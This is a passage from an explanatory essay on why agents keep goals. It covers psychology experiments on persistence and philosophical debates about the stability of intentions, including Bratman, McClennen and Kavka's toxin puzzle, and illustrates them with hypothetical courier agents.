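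A separate test suggests that attention plays a part. In a later session, pictures of the three kinds of seafood flashed in random places before each choice, and participants clicked where each had been. They located the kind they were collecting more accurately (*d* = 0.42) and faster (*d* = 0.61), even though they knew the test had no effect on the offers. People with a larger advantage in accuracy also tended to be more reluctant to abandon their catch (rank correlation 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.73).

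That correlation doesn't show whether attention causes persistence. In brain scans of the same participants, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, tracked progress towards a full net even between choices. The researchers then gave the task to 23 patients with brain damage in various places. The few with damage in this area were less biased towards staying, and they filled each net in 0.76 fewer turns on average than the other patients. This is better evidence that the area contributes to persistence, but it comes from only four or five people.

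### Momentum

In the fishing task, people lost their progress when they switched. Aenugu and O’Doherty (2025) removed that loss in *Building momentum*. Participants collected sets of seven tokens showing cats, hats or cars, and could leave a set and come back to it with all its tokens. Only complete sets earned points. One kind of token was easier to get than the others, with, for example, an 80% chance per attempt instead of 20%, and the easy kind changed every thirty rounds.

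Suppose a player has five cat tokens and one hat token when cats become hard to get and hats become easy. At a 20% chance per round, she needs ten rounds on average to get the last two cats. At 80%, she needs seven and a half to get the last six hats. She should collect hats, and she keeps her five cats in case cats become easy to get again.

Aenugu and O'Doherty compared people's choices with those of a program that looked ahead in this way. When the program did not choose the set with the most progress, people chose that set more often than the program's choice. They completed far fewer sets than the program. The test statistics for the first two experiments, with 44 and 50 people, imply a gap of about two standard deviations. In a third experiment, the researchers told players how much the chances differed, but not which token was the easy one. Players did better, but still favoured the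 fullest set more than the program did.

Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a quantity they call momentum:

momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress

Progress is the fraction of the set already collected. In the example, the cats have a momentum of 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the hats 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11, so a player who follows momentum stays with the cats. People also have to learn the new rates from experience, so a set that was filling quickly keeps some momentum after it slows down.

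A model built on this formula fitted people's choices better than several rivals, including one that looked ahead but learned the chances imperfectly. In the first experiment, it fitted 72% of participants better than a model that finds the easiest token and sticks with it. That share fell to 58% when players knew the size of the difference, and the players the rival model fitted better completed more sets.

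Momentum can't explain why people keep a goal they have just chosen, because they have made no progress yet, so the product is zero. Partly for this reason, the full model adds a separate term for each goal. If the effects that Chu and Schulz and Cheng and colleagues found are real, people must have at least one other source of stickiness.

### Three things a stable goal might do

In their 2025 review, Holton and colleagues argue that persistence that looks irrational in a laboratory may be useful elsewhere because it saves mental resources, protects a goal from interference and provides motivation.

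The first explanation is the argument from limited resources, applied to people. Holton and colleagues add that people may save effort by using a rough rule to choose a goal and planning carefully only how to reach it. In one study they describe, participants tended to choose goals that had brought rewards before, but planned flexibly how to reach them. In the restaurant game, people were much more willing to switch when pauses gave them time to think, which supports this explanation. The kitten stories suggest that it is not a complete explanation, because comparing five clicks with twenty takes almost no thought.

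The second purpose matters because preferences can reverse for a short time when a small reward is close. Someone who planned all day to cook may want a takeaway when she walks past the shop. A settled goal could protect her by making the shop less noticeable or less appealing, and philosophers have defended firm intentions on similar grounds. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which people who had been thinking of a personal goal, such as studying, were slower to recognise a word for something that might tempt them away from it, such as "basketball". The fading influence of alternatives in the fishing task looks like the same kind of protection. But those alternatives were sometimes better ways to fill a net, so the protection also blocked useful information.

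The third purpose is clearest in play. A child may spend half an hour building a tower of blocks and knock it down as soon as it is finished. She had no use for the tower, but the goal kept her practising. Chu and Schulz similarly suggest that a goal is rewarding as soon as a person adopts it, because she then knows what to think about and do next. The results of the token game also fit this account better than the idea of a filter that hides the alternatives. All three sets were on the screen, and players who had left the fullest one tended to come back to it, as though it carried a bonus.

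If people are motivated by the pursuit itself, the value of the outcome may affect their persistence less than one would expect. The business school Chicago Booth reports experiments by Kaitlin Woolley, Laura Giurge and Ayelet Fishbach, the largest of which followed 2,000 US citizens. People who enjoyed the actions a goal required stuck with it far longer than people who didn't, while how much they valued reaching it made only a marginal difference.

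### Crossing the Rubicon

In a family of psychological theories called Rubicon models, choosing a goal and pursuing it are separate phases. The name comes from the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army, after which he could not turn back. *Optimizing free will*, an essay on the website of the psychology society ISSEP, outlines Peter Gollwitzer's version, which has four stages: deliberation, planning, action and evaluation. During deliberation, a person compares possible goals. Once she has chosen one, she stops comparing and plans how to reach it.

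This explains why someone might keep the longer task without considering the shorter one, and it fits the shift of attention in the fishing task. But people sometimes give up a goal before finishing it, which they wouldn't do if they never reassessed the goals they had chosen. Fifteen of the fifty players in the restaurant game switched, and participants in the fishing task responded when their own offer collapsed. In another of Chu and Schulz's experiments, 41 adults chose a family of kittens to help and sometimes then learned that someone had already helped it. When that happened, they kept the longer task in an average of 0.85 of two stories, compared with 1.41 when the kittens still needed help.

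Holton and colleagues suggest a solution that keeps most of the Rubicon idea. People could stop comparing alternatives but keep monitoring the current goal, and reopen the choice when that goal falls below a stored standard, such as an expected rate of progress. Biologists similarly describe foraging animals as leaving a patch of food when it yields less than their stored estimate of the average for their surroundings, without inspecting every other patch. A courier using this rule might expect to earn 30 an hour and reconsider if delays cut that to 20. The courier would not notice an order worth 60 an hour that appeared while the current trip was going well.

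The rule resembles the one that Milou, the robot that fetched crisps, used to monitor its plan, and it has the same weakness. The stored average can reduce that weakness a little. If opportunities generally improve and the agent learns about them between goals, its standard rises, and it will leave a mediocre goal sooner next time.

### Sunk costs, escalation and the wish to win

People can keep a goal too long for several reasons, and the same remedy won't work for all of them. The best known is the sunk cost effect, for which Holton and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer. Researchers have found similar behaviour in rodents.

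A common explanation for why people stick with a goal is that they feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Suppose someone feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain, and can pay 40 for a chance of receiving 100. If she has spent nothing so far, she will want at least a 57% chance of success, because she could gain 60 or lose 40. If she is already 100 down, winning would only reduce her loss, so she will pay if the chance is at least 40%, which is also the break-even point. Her earlier loss makes her more willing to continue than she would have been to start, but she will continue with a losing bet only if she also feels each further loss less than the one before, as people often do when they are already far behind.

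In 1976, Barry Staw described how people may commit more to a decision that has turned out badly, instead of merely carrying on with it. Chu and Schulz give the examples of investors who keep putting money into clearly unprofitable projects, experienced pilots who fly on despite evident signs of danger, and doctors who persist with a treatment when better ones are available. Past spending needn't be the cause in every case. They also list misplaced optimism, a sense of personal responsibility and concern for reputation as explanations. A pilot who is too optimistic about the weather needs a better forecast, while an investor who fears embarrassment may need someone else to make the decision.

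Sidgwick's sportsman, who keeps playing to win after the game has stopped doing him any good, has a different problem. He would have to ask what he wanted from the game in the first place. Telling him to ignore the past wouldn't help, because he isn't trying to recover anything he has spent. The kitten stories may contain a mild case of this, since people who kept the longer task after someone else had already helped the kittens were pursuing a goal that had lost its point. But their choices split almost evenly, so some may have been answering carelessly.

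### Letting go

Failing to make progress on a goal is unpleasant, so psychologists have long been interested in whether people benefit from being able to give up goals they can't reach. Holton and colleagues describe a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) which found that people who were better able to let go of goals had better wellbeing, including less stress and fewer negative feelings. Among people at risk of depression, however, those who let go more easily had more depressive symptoms.

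Holton and colleagues suggest that depressive symptoms may make people give up too readily, in which case letting go would be a consequence of depression rather than its cause. Causation could also run either way in the result for the general population, since people with less stress may find it easier to let go. Which goals a person gives up probably matters most. Abandoning an unreachable goal frees time for another, but a person who abandons most of her goals may have little left to work for.

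The same person can also give up too soon at some times and persist too long at others. In another study that Holton and colleagues describe, people with more apathetic personalities continued a sequence of actions for too long. This trouble with stopping may be part of a wider difficulty in changing what they are doing. A single scale from "gives up easily" to "never gives up" would not capture this.

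### Useful stickiness and bias

Laboratory tasks measure performance in points or steps, and usually leave out the effort of thinking, the value of a reputation for reliability, and the temptations that a settled goal helps people resist. People may therefore lose points by following a habit that serves them well elsewhere. In the fishing task, for example, even the best possible improvement in attention might not have been worth much. Participants needed about seven turns to fill a net. If they could have saved 0.76 turns per net, as patients with damage to the relevant area did compared with other patients, they would have filled about five more nets in 300 turns and earned roughly £1.30 more for nearly an hour of closer attention.

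But you can think of a hidden benefit for almost any mistake, so the argument needs a test. One is to remove the supposed benefit and see whether people still persist. In the restaurant game, reconsidering may have taken longer than walking two extra steps, in which case staying was sensible. Players could think during the pause without losing any more time, and most of them then switched. Bias is a more likely explanation for the 30% who still stayed. In the token game, some players knew how much the chances differed and still favoured the fullest set too often, so a lack of information can't explain all of their mistakes.

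A second test is whether people adjust their commitment to their circumstances. Holton and colleagues point out that each purpose predicts stronger commitment in different conditions. If goals save mental effort, people should hold on more firmly when there are many alternatives or when learning about them is hard. If goals shield people from interference, commitment should rise when people expect temptation. If goals supply motivation, commitment should be stronger for abstract aims, such as climbing a mountain, than for satisfying hunger. A person who was equally committed in all these conditions would be showing a bias, even if it sometimes helped her. The results with pauses and observers show that commitment can change with circumstances, but Holton and colleagues leave open whether people can adjust it to the conditions that matter.

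## Whether it is rational to keep a goal that fresh thought would reject

An agent can have the best habit of reconsidering open to it and still, because of that habit, keep something it would do better to drop. Suppose the courier ignores unfamiliar side roads on its way to the depot. One in twenty would save it twenty minutes, worth 10 at its usual earnings. Checking a road takes two minutes, worth 1. If it checked a hundred roads, it would lose 100 to gain 50, so it does better to drive past them all. Today it drives past one of the good ones and ends up 9 worse off than if it had checked. (The road is part of the courier's plan, not its goal, but the same question arises for anything an agent has settled on.)

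Was it rational for the courier to drive past that road? Hinchman (2017) describes a similar problem for people. When someone forms an intention, she makes it rational, from her own point of view, to follow through later, even if reconsidering would lead her to abandon it. This is puzzling because one would expect her point of view when she acts to determine what is rational for her then.

Part of the answer is that a rational agent can be unlucky. Someone who turns down a lottery ticket that later wins has made no mistake, because she couldn't have known it would win. The courier can't tell the good roads from the bad ones without checking, so any habit it follows has to apply equally to both. Philosophers disagree much more about an agent that has checked and can see that its habit is about to produce a bad result.

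### Good habits and rule worship

In his 1992 paper, Bratman argues against a remark by the philosopher Donald Davidson that an intention is "like an interim report". On that view, an intention records what seems best given the agent's current beliefs, and nothing counts in favour of keeping it once those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman describes someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. She might arrive to find that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford them, or learn on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Either discovery gives her some reason to reconsider, but she doesn't have to, as she would if she learned that the theatre had burned down.

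If she did think again, she might still choose the theatre. She might prefer the quartet, but by too little to make up for the time and trouble of rethinking her evening. Or she might gain enough to justify the trouble, which Bratman calls a "would-change/worth-it" case. She would like to reconsider only in cases of this last kind, but she can't identify them without doing much of the thinking, so she relies on habit. Bratman then argues in steps:

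1. A habit of reconsideration is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of her rational desires is good enough.
2. If she fails to reconsider because of a reasonable habit, it is reasonable of her not to reconsider.
3. If it was also reasonable to form the intention in the first place, it is reasonable still to have it.
4. If it is reasonable to have the intention, it is reasonable to act on it.

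She can therefore act reasonably in buying the theatre ticket even when thinking again would have been worth it, provided she doesn't realise this.

Bratman's argument goes further than comparing the gain and loss from each check. Suppose a half-legible sign raises the chance that a side road is shorter to one in four. A check would now gain the courier 2.5 on average and take only 1. If the courier habitually ignores signs it can't read properly, it will drive on anyway. On this view, it acts reasonably as long as the habit does well enough over many trips.

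Bratman judges habits by their results and single decisions by the habits behind them, so he faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism. Rule utilitarians judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best consequences overall, but someone who made a promise to a dying person on a desert island would do more good by breaking it. A rule utilitarian tells her to keep it. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship", since she accepted the rule only for its consequences and can see that following it here has worse ones.

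Bratman responds by restricting his theory. If it is obvious to an agent that she would do better to reconsider, even after allowing for the time it takes, she has to reconsider unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. This can be obvious before she knows what to do instead. Her habit settles only the cases that are not obvious. If the courier passes a clear sign that reads "Depot: 20 minutes shorter", the courier can't defend driving on by pointing out how well its habit usually works.

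He thinks some good habits may do better without an exception for obvious cases, so he doesn't claim that every good habit already includes one. The exception is easy to justify for a habit that exists only to save thought, since a courier that has already read the sign can't save any thought by following the habit. It is harder to justify for a habit that benefits the agent because others can count on it, since an agent known to make exceptions may lose that benefit.

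Smith (1992), in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, replies that stability needs no special habits of this kind. Any system that takes time to reason has to schedule its thinking, and as a by-product it tends not to reconsider its intentions. For instance, a courier busy working out the order in which to unload its crates will pass a side road because it hasn't yet considered whether to take it. Scheduling explains less when the agent has time to spare, since an idle courier could check the road without putting off anything else.

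### Whether adopting a goal creates a reason

Suppose the courier, on a whim, picks the lower-paying of two equally distant depots. If adopting a goal created a strong enough reason to pursue it, the courier would have made the worse trip rational just by choosing it, and an agent could justify anything this way. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Bratman suspects that it is a problem for any theory on which intentions are stable simply because of what they are.

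His own theory is less exposed to it. In his view, an intention gives the agent "framework reasons", which affect what options she should consider but don't add weight to the intended option as an extra payment would. Their force depends on how well a life of planning satisfies her rational desires overall. The third step of his argument also requires that it was reasonable to form the intention, so a courier that picked the worse depot on a whim can't appeal to its good habits to justify the trip.

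Adopting a goal can still lead to new reasons, such as the courier's progress after an hour or the crew waiting at the depot. But the courier would have these reasons even if it dropped the goal.

Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, says that rational agents seem able to make an action rational by intending it, even if they would otherwise have had no reason to do it. In an example he borrows from Howard Sobel, someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. You get the nickel at once and keep it whether or not you hand over the pencil. It seems perfectly sensible to form the intention and then hand over the pencil, but this is easy to accept partly because handing someone a pencil takes no effort. The example doesn't settle what to do if the action is unpleasant.

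*The Normative Power of Resolutions* defends the stronger claim that resolutions, which are intentions people form to overcome an obstacle such as laziness, provide reasons much as promises do. A defender of this view can avoid crude bootstrapping by adding that foolish resolutions provide no reasons and that some events cancel even sensible ones, as when someone who has resolved to go jogging breaks both legs. The comparison with promises is weak in one respect, however, because you can apparently release yourself from a resolution whenever you like, whereas only your friend can release you from a promise to help her move house.

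### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an agent with an excellent reason to form an intention and an excellent reason not to act on it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, he will pay you tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind.

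You would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking, so you expect not to drink, and while you expect that, you don't really intend to. You can't get round this by planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either. The billionaire's terms rule out giving yourself a new reason to drink, such as a contract to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't.

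Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, which people base on reasons for acting much as they base beliefs on evidence, rather than commands they can give themselves at will. Here the reasons for intending conflict with the reasons for acting, so the agent must act irrationally, fail to form an intention she has every reason to form, or come to believe something false, for instance by persuading herself that she has to drink to get the money.

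McClennen thinks a rational agent can form the intention to drink the toxin and should then drink it. In his version of the puzzle, the scanner also tests whether you can carry out your plan. He recommends being a "resolute" chooser, who adopts a plan because it is worth having and then sticks to it. A resolute chooser gets a million dollars and a day's illness. Someone who would decide afresh in the afternoon and refuse the toxin fails the test and gets nothing.

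McClennen argues that Bratman ought to agree. Bratman says that stable intentions are useful partly because they let a person coordinate with herself at other times, and the toxin case seems to pose this kind of problem. Bratman accepts the point about coordination but not the conclusion. In the afternoon, you can choose only between being well and being ill, and being well is obviously better. His restriction therefore applies, and a policy of drinking can't justify drinking, however well the policy has paid.

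A resolute chooser may deny that she is worshipping a rule. She knew at midnight exactly what the afternoon would be like and has already thought about it, so she sees no need to reconsider. Bratman agrees that agents should not normally reconsider without new information, but he regards the toxin puzzle as a special case because the reasons for intending to drink the toxin are not reasons for drinking it.

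The resolute chooser is also much richer, which makes it hard to call her the less rational of the two. Kavka's comparison with belief suggests an answer. If the billionaire paid people to believe that the Earth is flat, those who managed it would be richer but would have no better evidence. The comparison works well for the intention but less well for the action, because a belief should fit the facts, whereas people make plans to improve their lives, and a life with a million dollars and one bad day is better than one with neither. Judging the whole plan therefore favors McClennen's view, while judging each action by what it can still bring about favors Bratman's.

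According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen requires a plan that the agent can defend both when she makes it and when she has to act on it. In a reply to Bratman, he and a co-author deny that he ever thought an agent should follow any policy that is beneficial overall. David Gauthier also defends acting on beneficial intentions, but holds that it is never rational to act on one if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. On his view, if the million dollars turned out to be counterfeit, you could pour the toxin away.

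These limits reduce the danger of rule worship, since an agent would no longer have to follow a plan that had brought her only harm. But it is unclear whether drinking the toxin meets McClennen's requirement. In the afternoon, you can defend having been a resolute person, because it made you rich, but it is much harder to defend taking the drink.

### A temptation that lasts an hour

Temptation can briefly reverse your preferences, whereas in the toxin case they never change. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) considers someone who knows she will be tempted to drink heavily at a party tonight. This morning she thinks that would be a bad idea and resolves to have only one glass. At the party she will think it better to drink more, and she will regret it afterwards if she does. Her resolution was meant to stop her from drinking more, but to keep it she must act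 against her judgment at the time.

In *Rational Resolve* (2004), the philosopher Richard Holton (not the Holton who studied the fishing task) cites evidence that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. This makes the problem harder, because the woman at the party may come to believe that a second glass really is best. Holton answers that she can rationally avoid reopening both the question of what she will do and the question of what it would be best to do. She then doesn't act against her judgment, because it would change only if she thought about the matter again.

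This is rational partly because she foresaw the change. She knew this morning that the party would make heavy drinking look better, whatever she learned in the meantime. She learns nothing new about drinking from a change of mind she could confidently predict, just as Ulysses learned nothing about the rocks by predicting what the sirens would make him believe. She also has the special reason to distrust her judgment that Bratman allowed for in 1992, so even his restricted theory can support not reconsidering.

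However, someone who refuses to think about her resolution at all may miss a good reason to drop it. If she has resolved to run every morning, she should ignore the wish to stay in bed, because she made the resolution to resist that wish, but she should not ignore a sharp pain in her knee. She needs a quick way to distinguish the temptation she expected from new information that could justify changing her plan, much like an artificial agent that has to decide which messages deserve thought.

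Holton's solution also depends on her not reconsidering. Bratman objects that people often do reconsider while tempted, and sometimes still resist. And if the temptation changes only her preferences, for example by making her care less about tomorrow for an hour, she may have no false belief to distrust.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) presents this as a general difficulty, using the example of someone who plans to watch one episode of a television show in her coffee break and wants another as soon as it ends. She seems to do better by her own standards if she stops. But if rationality consists in satisfying one's present preferences, the usual defences of resistance fail, including those that appeal to a good policy. She has to judge the policy by some set of preferences, and her present ones favour a second episode.

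She may still have a present reason to resist if one lapse leads to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes series of choices that serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. If watching a second episode today makes her likely to do so every day, she may already care enough about keeping later breaks short to go back to work. She no longer has this reason on the last day before her subscription ends.

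*Resolution and Resolve* questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that people should work out at every moment what is most rational then. It suggests, without a full argument, that philosophers adopted this assumption uncritically from fields such as economics. If they did, a tempted person's current preferences lose their special authority, but philosophers would still need to explain when her earlier resolution should count for more.

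### Governing oneself over time

A sceptic can accept all the practical advantages of settled goals and still deny that rationality requires stability. On this view, an agent who changes her mind makes a mistake only if she loses something by changing it, such as time, money or other people's trust. John Broome is close to this position, since he accepts only minimal requirements over time, such as that an intention should last until the agent reconsiders it.

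In his later work, Bratman tests such views with a problem he credits to Broome, using an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he can't say that either matters more. He decides to stay, later reopens the question, and decides to fight. Both times he acts on something he values, and he may have lost nothing by changing his mind, so a sceptic has nothing to criticise. Bratman calls this "shuffling" and thinks the young man governs himself at each moment but falls short of governing himself over time.

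Bratman supports this by comparing one person at different times with several people acting together. When people act together, each intends that they succeed partly through the others' intentions, and they fit their detailed plans to one another. Similarly, someone who decides in the afternoon how she will answer questions at an evening interview relies on her later self to carry out the strategy and fill in the details, and that later self acts on the earlier decision. The best comparison is perhaps with people who build a cathedral over several generations, because the early builders can influence the later ones but not the other way round. For the same reason, Bratman rejects McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. The earlier self is no longer there to respond if the later one breaks it.

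Hinchman connects the earlier and later selves differently, arguing that when people commit themselves to a course of action, they expect the story they are living out to move their later selves to follow through. Bratman allows that a narrative may provide this unity in many cases, but he considers acting "together" with oneself more basic.

Neither idea yet explains why the woman at the party should care about this morning's resolution when she now prefers to drink. Bratman considers several explanations. She might have bet that she would stop at one glass, but people sometimes resist without a bet. She might want her present judgment to agree with her earlier and later ones, but at the party she thinks those are mistaken. She might not want to waste her earlier efforts, but she may not have made any.

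He proposes instead that governing her own life over time is one of her final values. If she values this enough, she can favour keeping the resolution even at the party, and so resist the wine without acting against her own outlook. Otherwise, she will favour drinking it. The same value gives Sartre's young man some reason to stay with his mother, though possibly not a decisive one.

Bratman thinks this value doesn't support drinking the toxin, even though drinking it would also carry out an earlier intention, because the two agents will look back on their choices differently. The woman who stopped at one glass won't regret it the next day, but the person who drank the toxin will, because she made herself ill after the money was already hers. Bratman includes this later reflection in the time the plan covers, so drinking the toxin conflicts with the person's own later attitude.

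This test works only if people have the regrets Bratman assumes. A resolute chooser might regard a day of illness as her side of a deal and look back on it with satisfaction. Bratman could reply that she is confused, since drinking brought her nothing. But then he would be relying on his original objection to drinking, and the regret would add little to it.

The sceptic can also accept most of this account. Someone who values governing herself over time has a reason to be steady, just as someone who values playing the violin has a reason to practise. It doesn't follow that someone who lacks this value is irrational when she changes her mind. Bratman addresses the rational force of planning norms separately in *Rational Planning Agency*, where he hopes to answer what he calls "trenchant challenges" from J. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya.

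### Where the verdicts differ

The main positions give these verdicts on the three cases:

| Position | A side road the courier has not examined | The party, once she has thought again | The toxin, once the money has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about stability | Drive past, because checking takes time | Do what her present reasons favour | Don't drink |
| Restricted habits (Bratman in 1992) | Drive past | Drop the resolution if that is obviously better and she has no reason to distrust her judgment | Don't drink |
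| Resolute choice (McClennen) | Drive past | Keep the resolution if she can defend the plan at both times | Drink |
| Self-governance (Bratman in 2017) | Drive past | Keep the resolution if governing herself over time matters enough to her | Don't drink |

All four positions allow the courier to drive past a road it hasn't examined, even a good one, and to turn round if it learns that the depot has closed. They differ on agents that have thought again and learned nothing unexpected. At the party, the benefit of keeping the resolution still lies ahead, and the question is whether the agent's low opinion of it during the temptation should settle what the agent does. With the toxin, the benefit lies in the past, so drinking can be rational only if we judge the plan as a whole.

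Designers of artificial agents could plausibly face the last case, because an agent's program can be read. Suppose a depot pays 20 at noon to any courier that is certain to make a four o'clock pickup, and checks this by reading the courier's program. At four, the courier could earn 5 more by doing something else. A courier whose program allows exceptions for obviously better offers doesn't get the 20 and earns only the 5. One that allows no exceptions gets the 20 and forgoes the 5, so it finishes the day 15 ahead of the other.

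Bratman suggests that designers can justifiably leave out the exception. They choose whichever policy works best over the long run, and don't have to decide when the time comes whether to follow it. His objection to rule worship applies to "reflective" agents, who want to justify both the rules they accept and their particular actions. He therefore conjectures that an unrestricted theory may suit the design of artificial agents even though it doesn't suit people.

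Both replies to his paper reject this division. McClennen and his co-author hold that their view of planning needs no separate standards for people and machines. Smith argues that reflection can't override every rule of practical reasoning, so people's supposed ability to evaluate their own reasoning doesn't justify treating them differently from machines.

Bratman's argument seems to draw the line in a different place from his conclusion. The argument depends on whether an agent asks for reasons for its individual actions, and a machine might do that too. Suppose that at four o'clock, with the 20 safely in its account and a better offer waiting, the courier could ask why it should make the pickup. It would then be in the same position as the person with the toxin. If it could also act on its answer, the depot would have seen that in its program and would not have paid.
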